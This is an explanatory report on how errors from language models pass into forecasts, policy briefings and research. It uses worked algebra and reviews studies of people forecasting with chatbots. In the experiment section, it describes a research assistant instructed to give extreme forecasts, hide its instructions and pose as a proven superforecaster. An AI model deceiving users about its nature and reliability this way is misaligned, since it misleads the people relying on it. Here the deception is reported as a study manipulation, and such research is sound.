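# How Errors from Language Models Enter the Judgments of Forecasters, Policy Analysts and Researchers

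## What forecasters and analysts take from language models, and how it can go wrong

Language models are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that produce text in response to a request. Forecasters, policy analysts and researchers use them to look up facts, find studies, estimate quantities, sort data and shorten long documents. Some of the answers are wrong, and some of these errors end up in forecasts, briefings and published papers under a person's name. How often that happens depends partly on the models and partly on what people do with the answers.

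In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a foreign ministry has one afternoon to write a two-page briefing on whether a ceasefire abroad will last another six months. The minister wants it before deciding whether to leave aid staff in the country. The analyst asks a language model for a base rate (how often ceasefires of this kind break down, which forecasters use as a starting point), a study that supports it, and the probability that this particular ceasefire breaks down. The answer contains a base rate of 30%, a citation that names an article's two authors, journal and year, and a probability of 35%. The analyst puts all three in the briefing.

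Suppose all of it is wrong. The 30% base rate combines local truces, many of which last only days, with national agreements, and the figure for national agreements alone would be 10%. The article does not exist. The 35% forecast is the wrong base rate plus five points for recent shelling, so a sounder forecast would have been 15%. The forecast repeats the error in the base rate, and the nonexistent article makes both figures look better supported than they are, but to the minister these look like separate pieces of evidence that agree.

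### The kinds of input

A fact is something a person can check against a record, such as the date of an agreement, the wording of a clause or the number of troops on a border. A language model can get a fact wrong or give an out-of-date version. It can also attach a correct number to the wrong thing, as with the 30%, which is harder to catch because a quick search may well turn up the same number.

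A citation to a work that does not exist is a fabricated reference, whether a person or a language model produced it. A citation to a real work may give the wrong authors or year, or the work may not support the claim. A library search will usually show whether an article exists, but someone has to read the article to check whether it supports the claim.

Analysts cannot look up whether a language model's numerical estimate is right, such as a 35% probability that a ceasefire breaks down. The outcome is known only six months later, and even then one outcome cannot show that 35% was too high. The reasoning the model gives for the number is not a safe guide to it either. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can produce a coherent chain of steps and then a conclusion that the steps do not support. This is particularly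 hard to notice in forecasting, because the true outcome is unknown when the decision has to be made.

A data label is a category that a model assigns to an item. For example, a researcher with 20,000 news reports might have a model mark whether each one describes a ceasefire violation. A few random errors hardly matter in a collection that size, but a consistent bias does. If the model marks shelling by one side as a violation more readily than shelling by the other, every count based on the labels will be biased in the same direction, and collecting more reports will not correct it.

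A summary can contradict its source text or the facts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls a contradiction of the supplied text "intrinsic" and output that conflicts with the training data or with reality "extrinsic". Its example of an intrinsic error is a summary which states that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article states that the regulator approved it in 2019. A summary can also mislead when every sentence is true, if it leaves out an important fact. Framing can mislead in a similar way. Accepting the phrase "ceasefires of this kind" largely determined the analyst's forecast.

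A hallucination is a false statement or nonexistent source that a language model presents as real. This definition covers the missing article and the inverted vaccine story, but not a poor estimate or a slanted selection of true facts, which can do as much damage. Cossio also sets out a proof, from earlier work by other researchers, that hallucination is unavoidable. For any computable language model, there is some computable set of correct answers on which the model, at every stage of its training, errs on infinitely many inputs. The proof constructs this set by listing the model's successive states and choosing answers that differ from the output of each. The result is weaker than it sounds because an answer set constructed this way gives no error rate for the questions an analyst would ask. The theorem also counts any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, including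 "I don't know".

### From the request to the decision

The problem in the ministry began with the analyst's request. The analyst wrote "ceasefires of this kind" without naming the kind, and asked for a study that supports the figure, which invites a language model to supply one even if none exists. The model's answer then introduced the error, in the same even prose as the text around it.

Automation bias can affect how the analyst reads the output. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. The analyst shows the first form by copying the 30% into the briefing. The second form appears when the analyst pastes the draft back into the chat before sending it and asks for a list of mistakes. The list includes a misspelt name but nothing about the article, so the analyst stops looking. Experimenters study this stage with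 planted errors, which they put into a model's output to see whether people catch them.

A model's answer can influence even an analyst who distrusts it. Suppose an analyst who would have written 15% without help sees the model's 35%, decides it deserves no credence, and then writes 25%. This is anchoring, in which a number someone has seen pulls their later estimate towards it by more than its information warrants. In ordinary work, anchoring is hard to distinguish from sensible learning, because a model's number usually carries some information and a person who moves towards it may be right to do so. One remedy is for people to write down their own judgment before they see the model's, so that there is at least a record of what they thought.

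The finished briefing then doesn't show where its claims came from. The chat may have included an "approximately" and a suggestion to verify the source, but the briefing states the claim without qualification and adds a footnote. The minister cannot see that the base rate and the probability came from the same chat, and weighs them as the ministry's own work.

Other people reuse the briefing. A colleague in another department quotes the 30%, a researcher copies the footnote, and a web page repeats both, where a search tool may find them for the next person who asks. Analysts elsewhere may also have put the same question to the same model. If their briefings agree, the agreement can come from a shared error, which several people or models make in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. A search of the journal's website that afternoon would have shown that the article was not there,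 but checking the 30% would have required someone to ask what the number counted.

### When following the model is the better choice

None of this means the analyst should have ignored the model. We need a measure of accuracy to judge whether someone did well to follow it, and judgmental forecasting has a good one. Judgmental forecasters weigh evidence and state a number, whereas statistical forecasters run a formula over past data. Xu and colleagues describe the task for events as giving the probability that the answer to a question will be "yes", where the question has a fixed date and a fixed rule for what counts as yes, and the forecaster uses only information available before the decision.

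The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For the ceasefire:

- If it holds, the 35% forecast scores (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225 and the 15% forecast scores 0.0225.
- If it breaks down, the 35% forecast scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 and the 15% forecast scores 0.7225.

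The 15% forecast is sounder, but it scores worse than the 35% forecast whenever the ceasefire fails, so a single case proves little. Over many ceasefires of which 15% fail, the average squared error is 0.1275 for the 15% forecast and 0.1675 for the 35% forecast. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 35% forecast's twenty-point error.

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (adopting the advice fully). The analyst who went from 15% to 25% after seeing 35% moved ten of a possible twenty points, a weight of 0.5. Whether that is too much or too little depends on whether the analyst or the model is usually closer to the truth. A weight of 0.5 is about right if they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, but too low if the model is much more accurate.

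Over-reliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. If an analyst working alone would get 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the model would get 85, an analyst who always follows the model will make 15 mistakes instead of 30. All 15 count as over-reliance, so a researcher who counted only those would report harm even though the analyst did better with the model. If the model got only 60 right, always following it would leave the analyst with ten fewer correct answers than working alone. Ideally, the analyst would follow the model only when it is right, but that requires some way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and fluent prose doesn't show which are which.

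A model's good record on one sort of task is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because they answer expert-level science questions but still have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Forecasters and analysts therefore have to compare people with models separately for each kind of input.

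### How good the answers are in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a useful gauge of how models handle facts. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as 3,000 open-answer questions, which models face without tools such as web search. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know, as the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the newest figures, from November, which are 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the older GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra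 has a higher rate than these older results even though only one model answers more of the questions correctly, so newer or better-informed models are not necessarily more cautious.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 questions in 100 right and, at a rate of 11%, answers four or five of the other 42 wrongly, so about one in fourteen of its answers is false. The share for Opus 5.5 has to be inferred. If the test's overall score is right answers minus wrong ones, which fits the published numbers for both Gemini models, Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. About one in five of its answers is then false, a higher share than Carbon's even though it gets more questions right. The questions are hard, because when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the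 test in October, it removed those that had become too easy. An analyst who asks easier questions and uses a model that searches the web should meet fewer errors. Recall is still a weak spot, though. On another test in the firm's index, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each score 78% on reasoning questions but only 58% and 50%, respectively, on knowledge questions.

The probabilities that language models give look much better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero means equal performance. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. A statistical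 tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, and four of the professionals individually outscored every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses a 2024 snapshot of human performance, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair. It does not apply to Wilson's result, because professionals in Metaculus' *FutureEval* make new forecasts on a share of the questions each season. Such live contests also avoid a flaw that Xu and colleagues find in tests on past events, where the training data may already contain the outcome. In *Tetlock Among the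 Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view from a year earlier that models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

The bots in these contests differ somewhat from the chatbots analysts use. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes an AI forecaster as usually a model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to lead it through a long research process. This is slower and more expensive than a chat. How a bot is built seems to matter a good deal. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the team fell 12.08 points behind the professionals. If an analyst types one question into a chat window and gets "35%" a few seconds later, no comparable contest record supports that number.

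## Formal models of how an error is passed on

How much of a language model's error reaches a decision-maker depends on how people use the model's answer. An analyst may combine it with their own estimate, or start from it and revise it as news comes in. Many analysts may each do this, and someone may then average their results. Simple algebra describes these cases and shows that a model can make every member of a group more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. The worked examples use invented figures.

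### One person and one model

Suppose a person gives the model's number a weight of w and their own estimate the rest:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × model's estimate

Subtracting the true value from both sides gives the same rule for errors:

final error = (1 − w) × own error + w × model's error

A model error of e therefore adds w × e to the final estimate. If the weight w is 0.4 and the model's estimate is 20 too high, 8 of those 20 carry over into the final estimate. A weight of 0.4 is realistic. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found average weights of 0.32 to 0.48, depending on how good the advice seemed.

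The person's own error shrinks to 60% of its original size, which is why a flawed model can still help. Someone who started 30 too low ends up only 10 too low, and someone who started 30 too high ends up 26 too high. These figures assume that the person asks once. If they ask again, get the same number and move another 40% of the remaining distance, the model's contribution grows from 8 to 12.8, although they have learned nothing new. After a third round, it reaches 15.7.

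New data reduce the effect of a language model's error. Statisticians call a starting estimate that data later revise a prior, and some researchers now ask language models to supply one. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, derive how an error in that prior affects the final estimate. In the simplest case, with n measurements that each have a standard deviation of σ, the weight on the model's number is σ² / (σ² + nτ²), where τ is the model's stated uncertainty. If σ = 30 and τ = 10, the weight is 0.9 after one measurement, 0.5 after nine and 0.09 after ninety-one, so a model error of 20 adds 18, 10 and 1.8 respectively to the final estimate's error.

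By the same calculation, this wrong prior gives a better estimate than no prior for up to four measurements and a worse one from the fifth on. If the model's number had come with an uncertainty of 20, it would have helped at every sample size. Much of the harm therefore comes from overconfidence. Zou and Liu found that the models' stated uncertainties were unreliable, with ranges that contained the right value anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time.

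### Two hundred people and one model

Averaging many estimates works because people's errors differ and partly cancel. Suppose 200 people estimate a quantity, and their own errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. They all ask the same model, get the same number, which is 20 too high, and give that number a weight of 0.4. "Typical error" here means the square root of the average squared error, so unrelated parts combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

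| | One person | Average of 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error without the model | 30 | 30 / √200 = 2.1 |
| What remains of people's own error | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 18 / √200 = 1.3 |
| Error taken from the model | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 8 |
| Typical error with the model | √(18² + 8²) = 19.7 | √(1.3² + 8²) = 8.1 |

Each person's typical error falls by a third, but the typical error of the average estimate nearly quadruples. All 200 estimates share the 8-point error.

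The average of nine people's estimates has a typical error of exactly 10 with or without this model, so the model makes the average more accurate for smaller groups and less accurate for larger ones. With 200 people, the average gets worse once the model is off by more than about 4.2, but each person still benefits until the model is off by 60. Between those limits, people who judge the model by their own results have good reason to keep using it.

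The average is less accurate because people share the same error. If each person had consulted a different source, with independent errors of typically 20, individuals would still be off by 19.7, but the average would be off by only 1.4.

Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, tested this contrast on 600 people. Groups of four estimated a room temperature over 25 rounds, using a thermometer and one another's earlier estimates. In some groups, the software distorted each estimate separately for every reader. In others, it distorted the estimate once, before storing it, so several readers could see the same wrong number. Both kinds of distortion came from the same range, but in a group of four, stored distortions add three times as much variance to the group's average as separate ones. Groups with stored distortions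 spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value. According to the researchers' analysis, people in these groups followed their peers no more strongly than people in the other groups did, but the numbers they followed had more similar errors.

An average weight of 0.4 can hide a mixture of habits, so it need not mean that everyone moves 40% of the way. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats this warning from Soll and Larrick. Suppose 120 of the 200 people ignore the model and 80 copy it. The mean is still about 8 too high. About 90 estimates lie below the model's number and the next 80 are identical to it, so the median, or middle estimate, will usually be the model's number, which is 20 too high. Taking the median protects a crowd from a few wild guesses, but here it produces a larger error than taking the mean.

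### When people already share a bias

So far people's own errors have centred on zero. If people share a bias b, the crowd's bias after it consults the model is (1 − w) × b + w × e. With everything else as before, the average of 200 people changes as follows:

| People's own shared bias | Typical error without the model | Typical error with the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| 10 too high | 10.2 | 14.1 |
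| 20 too high | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| 40 too high | 40.1 | 32.0 |
| 20 too low | 20.1 | 4.2 |

A model whose estimates are too high helps a crowd whose own estimates are even higher, and it helps most crowds whose estimates are too low. Evidence that a model is biased therefore doesn't show that it harms a crowd unless we also know how accurate the crowd would have been without it.

Research on influential people suggests the same. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) models a crowd's estimate as a weighted average of one person's first guess and the mean of everyone's. This is the same formula with a person in place of the language model. In a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants, concentrated influence tended to improve the crowd's estimate when the first guesses had a long tail of very high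 values, and to worsen it when they followed a bell curve. A few enormous guesses can make a plain average far too high, and extra weight on one ordinary guess brings it back down. The parallel with language models is imperfect because the influential person is a random member of the crowd, whereas a popular model is the same adviser in every crowd.

An organiser can sometimes remove part of a shared error without knowing the truth. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) builds on work by Palley and Soll in which each person gives an estimate and also guesses the average of everyone else's. Suppose the truth is 100, the model's number is 120 and everyone gives the model's number a weight of 0.4. The estimates then average 108. In Rilling's theory, people expect others to rely on shared information, so their guesses about others average 112.8. Three times the average estimate minus twice the average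 guess gives 98.4, which is off by 1.6 instead of 8. The method beat the plain average on all twelve sets of human estimates in Rilling's tests. But it relies on people knowing that others have seen the same information, and analysts who consult a chatbot in private may not know that.

The model may also learn from the people it has influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback. People repeatedly blend the beliefs of those they listen to with the output of an AI system, which keeps updating on what people believe. Although the system starts with no false information, it can pull the group away from the plain average of what its members first knew, because beliefs it has already shaped count again as evidence. If it updates too quickly, almost no way of weighting people's beliefs in its training improves the result across all the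 social networks in the paper. The theorem concerns guarantees across all these networks, so a particular system may still help a particular group. In the same theory, systems that each serve one community or topic improve learning in every case.

### Asking several models

An analyst who distrusts one model may ask three and feel reassured if they agree. How much that is worth depends on r, the correlation between their errors. If n advisers have errors of the same size and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average is (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). With m independent advisers it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

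effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three advisers with r = 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones. If each is typically off by 30, their average is typically off by 24.5, compared with 17.3 if they were independent. As more advisers are added, the effective number approaches 1 / r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand count as fewer than two. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine language models counted as about 2.2 independent ones, and a method that does not assume equal correlations gave almost the same figure. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 model configurations counted as about 2.6.

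Correlated errors also make agreement between models weaker evidence that they are right. If two models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, they are both wrong on 4% of questions when their errors are independent and on 12% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The gap widens rapidly in larger panels. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) simulates panels whose members share a source of error. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. In the simulation, a correlation of 0.5 raises this to about one in 66.

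Averaging repeated answers from one model reduces error the least. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 small and mid-sized models answer questions that call for rough numerical estimates. They split each error into a part that recurs whenever a model answers the same question and a part that changes from one answer to the next. The changing parts were independent, as averaging requires, but the recurring part typically accounted for 91% of the variance. Averaging thirty answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been centred on the truth. Medians and trimmed means do not remove the recurring part, because an error shared by every answer shifts them by the same amount.

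Zou and Liu likewise found that 20 answers from a newer commercial model were no more accurate than one. They also prove that if a researcher pools such answers as though they were independent, adding more answers keeps shrinking the stated uncertainty but does not remove the shared bias, so the researcher becomes more confident in the wrong value.

An adviser whose errors differ from those of other advisers can be more useful than an accurate one who shares their errors. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fitted weights to 15 models' forecasts on past questions and tested them on 94 later ones. The size of a model's weight was related to how little its errors correlated with the others' and hardly at all to its accuracy. The weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.241, which is clearly better than the plain average's 0.313 but only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering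 50%.

### Base rates and new evidence

A forecaster who starts from a base rate and then learns something new should update it with the rule doctors use for test results, which *Bayes at the Bedside* gives as new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence appears when the event is coming as when it is not. For example, if troops move towards the front before 60% of ceasefire breakdowns but in only 20% of comparable periods without one, the movement has a likelihood ratio of 3.

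Suppose a model gives a base rate of 20% when the right figure is 5%, and the forecaster then sees the troops move.

- From 5%, the odds go from 1/19 to 3/19, which is a probability of 14%.
- From 20%, the odds go from 1/4 to 3/4, which is a probability of 43%.

Although the forecaster has handled the evidence perfectly, the error has grown from 15 percentage points to 29, and the expected penalty in Brier score has risen from about 0.02 to 0.09. The error is constant on the odds scale, where the wrong odds are 4.75 times too high both before and after the update. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this form, in which an error in the starting value carries through to the end.

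More evidence of the same strength first widens the gap and then narrows it. After a second independent piece the forecasts are 69% and 32%, and after a fifth they are 98% and 93%. A bad base rate therefore does most harm when the evidence is suggestive but not decisive, as it often is in policy work. Clinicians surveyed in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* made a similar error without AI. They overestimated the probability of disease by two to ten times, both before and after testing, mostly because their starting estimates were too high.

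The likelihood ratio can also be wrong. If the model gives it as 6 instead of 3, the forecaster arrives at 24% with the correct base rate and 60% with the wrong one. Double counting also inflates the ratio. If two chats cite the same report and the forecaster treats them as separate evidence, the ratio becomes 9 instead of 3, and the estimate becomes 32% instead of the correct 14%.

### Estimates built from several factors

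Many policy estimates are calculated by multiplying several figures together. To estimate how many people would flee if the ceasefire failed, an analyst might multiply the region's population (2 million) by the share who live near the front (20%) and the share of those who would leave (30%), which gives 120,000. If a language model supplies all three figures and each is 25% too high, none looks absurd on its own, but the estimate rises to about 234,000, which is 1.25³, or about 1.95, times the correct number.

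Independent errors partly cancel in a product too. Suppose an estimate has four factors, each typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they add up like random steps on a logarithmic scale, and the product is typically off by a factor of 1.5 to the power of √4, or 2.25. If all four errors are always in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. In division, errors in the same direction offset each other, so two numbers that are both 25% too high give the right ratio.

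Some evidence suggests that errors will go in the same direction. All 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. An estimate that multiplies several small quantities could therefore compound the overestimates. However, the tests covered final answers to such problems, not the separate factors, and none of the models was among today's strongest.

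### Long chains of facts, and checks on them

A briefing may also depend on many small facts. Suppose it contains twenty, each with a 97% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent. The chance that all twenty are correct is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The briefing therefore has a 46% chance of containing at least one error, which would undermine any conclusion that depends on all twenty facts.

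If a checker corrects 60% of the errors in the briefing and adds none, the error rate per fact falls from 3% to 1.2%, and the chance of at least one error falls to about 21%. A second check that independently catches 60% of the remaining errors lowers that chance to about 9%. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 21%. This can happen when both checkers search the same web pages, or when the analyst asks the model that wrote the draft to review it twice.

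Even checkers who work separately may miss the same errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person disagreed with the AI only 47% of the time, probably because some cases mislead both people and AI systems. The procedure was still more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice, because the AI was usually right.

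Errors in the facts themselves can also be related. Suppose the twenty facts come from four sources, five from each, and every source has a 3% chance of being entirely wrong. The chance of any error drops to 11%, but any error then affects at least five facts. The wrong facts may also support one another, as the invented article and the wrong base rate did in the ministry's briefing.

### What the formulas leave to measurement

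The results depend heavily on the weight people give to a model, the correlation between errors and the share of errors that a check catches, none of which can be derived by algebra. In the 200-person example, the model adds 4 points of error at w = 0.2 and 12 at w = 0.6. Three advisers are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones at r = 0.1 and to barely more than one at r = 0.9. For the twenty facts, the chance that at least one error remains after one check is 35% if the check catches 30% of errors and 6% if it catches 90%.

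Some of these quantities have been studied more than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that studies of forecasting by language models have focused on accuracy and paid little attention to whether the models' errors are correlated. The quantities may also change together. A person who comes to trust a model may give its numbers more weight and check its facts less often, so a catch rate measured in the first week of use may overstate the share of errors that person catches a year later.

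## Experiments in which people forecast with a model's help

In theory, a flawed model can make individual forecasters more accurate but their combined forecast less accurate, because they share its errors. The largest experiment on forecasting with a language model found this pattern, but only after the researchers left out one of its six questions. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,152 people through an online platform and analysed the answers of the 991 who passed an attention check and exchanged messages with a chatbot. On 21 November 2023, participants predicted six figures for December, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea during the month and the price of a dollar in roubles at the end of the month. They could enter any number.

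### A good assistant and a bad one

The researchers gave each participant one of three chatbots at random, on web pages that looked the same. The good assistant ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Its instructions described a superforecaster who starts from base rates, weighs the evidence for and against, and often gives a range. The "noisy" assistant ran on the same model, with instructions to ignore base rates, admit no uncertainty and make forecasts very different from any historical trend. It also had to hide these instructions and pose as a superforecaster with an excellent record. People in the control group got DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, with instructions to be helpful but not to forecast.

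To put errors on six very different questions on one scale, the researchers capped extreme errors and divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant, which had instructions to help people, and 0.64 with the noisy one, which had instructions to mislead them. The good assistant cut individual error by 24% and the noisy one by 28%. The gap between them could easily be chance (p = 0.391), so the two assistants apparently helped people about equally.

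The results vary a lot by question. The table shows the error of each assistant's own forecast when the researchers simply typed in the question, followed by the average error of the people in each group.

| Question | Good assistant's own forecast | Noisy assistant's own forecast | People's error: control | People's error: good assistant | People's error: noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
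| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers on arXiv | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar in roubles | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

### The bitcoin question

Bitcoin's hash rate is the number of guesses per second that computers make as they compete to add the next block of transactions. Participants had to forecast it in terahashes, or trillions of guesses, per second, and the answer was around 500 million. Many people seem to have entered a number close to Bitcoin's price, which was around $40,000 at the time. Those with the noisy assistant were at most half as likely to do so, and they scored better on this question because their median forecast was about 100,000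 times as high.

Schoenegger and colleagues say they are unsure why this happened. Both assistants' own forecasts were on the right scale, so anyone who copied either one would have avoided the worst errors. Errors on this question were large enough to determine how the two assistants compare. In the control group, they were more than twice as large as on any other question.

| | Good assistant | Noisy assistant | Control |
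|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error, all six questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Individual error, without the hash rate | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Error of the group median, all six questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Error of the group median, without the hash rate | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Without the bitcoin question, the noisy assistant still cut individual error by 29%, but the median forecast of the group that used it had nearly twice the error of the control group's median. The likely reason is that its users erred in the same direction, since the assistant's own forecasts were too high on all six questions. People in the control group were further off on average, but presumably in both directions.

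This is weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers dropped the question after seeing the data, which makes the analysis exploratory, and with all six questions the noisy assistant's group has the best median of the three. Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the effect on crowds. It is also unclear what the medians measure. The researchers present them as a test of the median forecast, but they describe taking the median of the outcome variable, which elsewhere in the study is each person's error. If they did that, 0.28 is the median participant's error, and the noisy assistant would have prevented very large errors while making the typical person less accurate than the typical person in the control group.

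### How much of the assistant's error got through

The noisy assistant's forecast of migrant arrivals was almost six times the true figure. If people had given it a typical weight of 0.4, it would have added 188 percentage points to their error. Yet its users did slightly better on this question than the control group. We can't work out how much weight people gave the assistant from these two sets of errors, because one is in per cent and the other in standard deviations. Participants also recorded no forecast before they opened the chat, so the researchers could not calculate the weight that way either.

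Most of the results fit the explanation that the assistants helped by preventing very large errors. People who know nothing about a quantity can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and even a bad number on the right scale keeps them closer than that. The noisy assistant overestimated the number of flights by 46%, but its users' average error on that question was 0.03, which makes sense if some people in the control group were off by enormous amounts. The researchers' charts also show that most of the noisy assistant's advantage came from fewer forecasts at the cap on extreme errors. The researchers had planned to apply this cap only to the control group, but departed from that plan after finding that outliers made the groups differ by up to a thousandfold on some questions.

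If this explanation is right, the benefit may not extend to the ministry analyst, who already knows roughly how long ceasefires last and would forecast worse by adopting an estimate several times too high. The experiment found no difference between more and less skilled forecasters, but it included no experts and measured skill with only three short questions about events and people's guesses about one another's answers. The noisy assistant helped less on the harder questions once the bitcoin question was excluded, but the only "hard" question left was the one on migrant arrivals.

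The experiment also had no group that forecast without a model. The control group used a weaker chatbot that refused to forecast, so it is impossible to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of getting a number at all. Xu and colleagues similarly note that the study does not isolate the mechanism behind the gain. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that their assistants made people forecast worse than they would have without a model, but they cannot rule this out with their data.

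### A chatbot against web search

A smaller experiment from the same autumn did include people without a chatbot. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked people at the University of Auckland to predict 24 results of an unpublished study on how observers judge men and women who show anger at work. Everyone first forecast alone. A random 116 people could then question a GPT-4 chatbot, while another 107 could search the web but not use AI chatbots. Afterwards, both groups could revise their forecasts.

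The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with web search. Only the improvement with the chatbot was statistically significant. Lippert and colleagues also compared the two improvements directly and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.11), so the results do not show that the chatbot helped more than web search.

People seem to have used the chatbot too little. GPT-4 on its own had a median error of 0.09, the same as a group of 119 researchers. The students and others in the chatbot group closed only about a fifth of the gap between themselves and the model. The chatbot's answers depended on what each person asked, and some may never have asked it for a forecast.

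In this experiment, the squared error of the chatbot group's average forecast fell from 0.13 to 0.08, but the web-search group's also fell, from 0.17 to 0.13. GPT-4's own average forecast had an error of only 0.03, so it was accurate enough to improve the chatbot group's average.

### Three styles of use

Averages can hide large differences between the people who use a model. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study of 78 adults in Berkeley, California, and analyses data from 77 of them. Participants worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts. The questions came from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve teams had no language model, and fourteen had one of four models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini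 3 Pro.

Ming then sorted the participants who had a model by how they used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it, often exploring what could make a forecast wrong while the model supplied the data. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

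| Forecasters | Number of people | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, average | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket prices | – | 3.5 |

The Validators did worse than people alone and worse than a coin toss, which is surprising because checking a prior guess sounds like good practice. Overconfidence could produce a result like this, since someone who was completely certain on every question and wrong on three out of ten would score 30. Ming's notes suggest that Validators used the model to support their reasoning rather than challenge it.

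But only nine people worked this way, the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.6 to 42.7, and nobody assigned them to this style. Poor forecasters may have been more likely to ask for confirmation, in which case the style did not cause the errors. Teammates also talked to one another, so the nine results may not be independent. Averaging over all three styles avoids having to sort people afterwards. On that average, people with a model scored about 13.6, little better than the 14.7 of people without one and much worse than any of the models alone.

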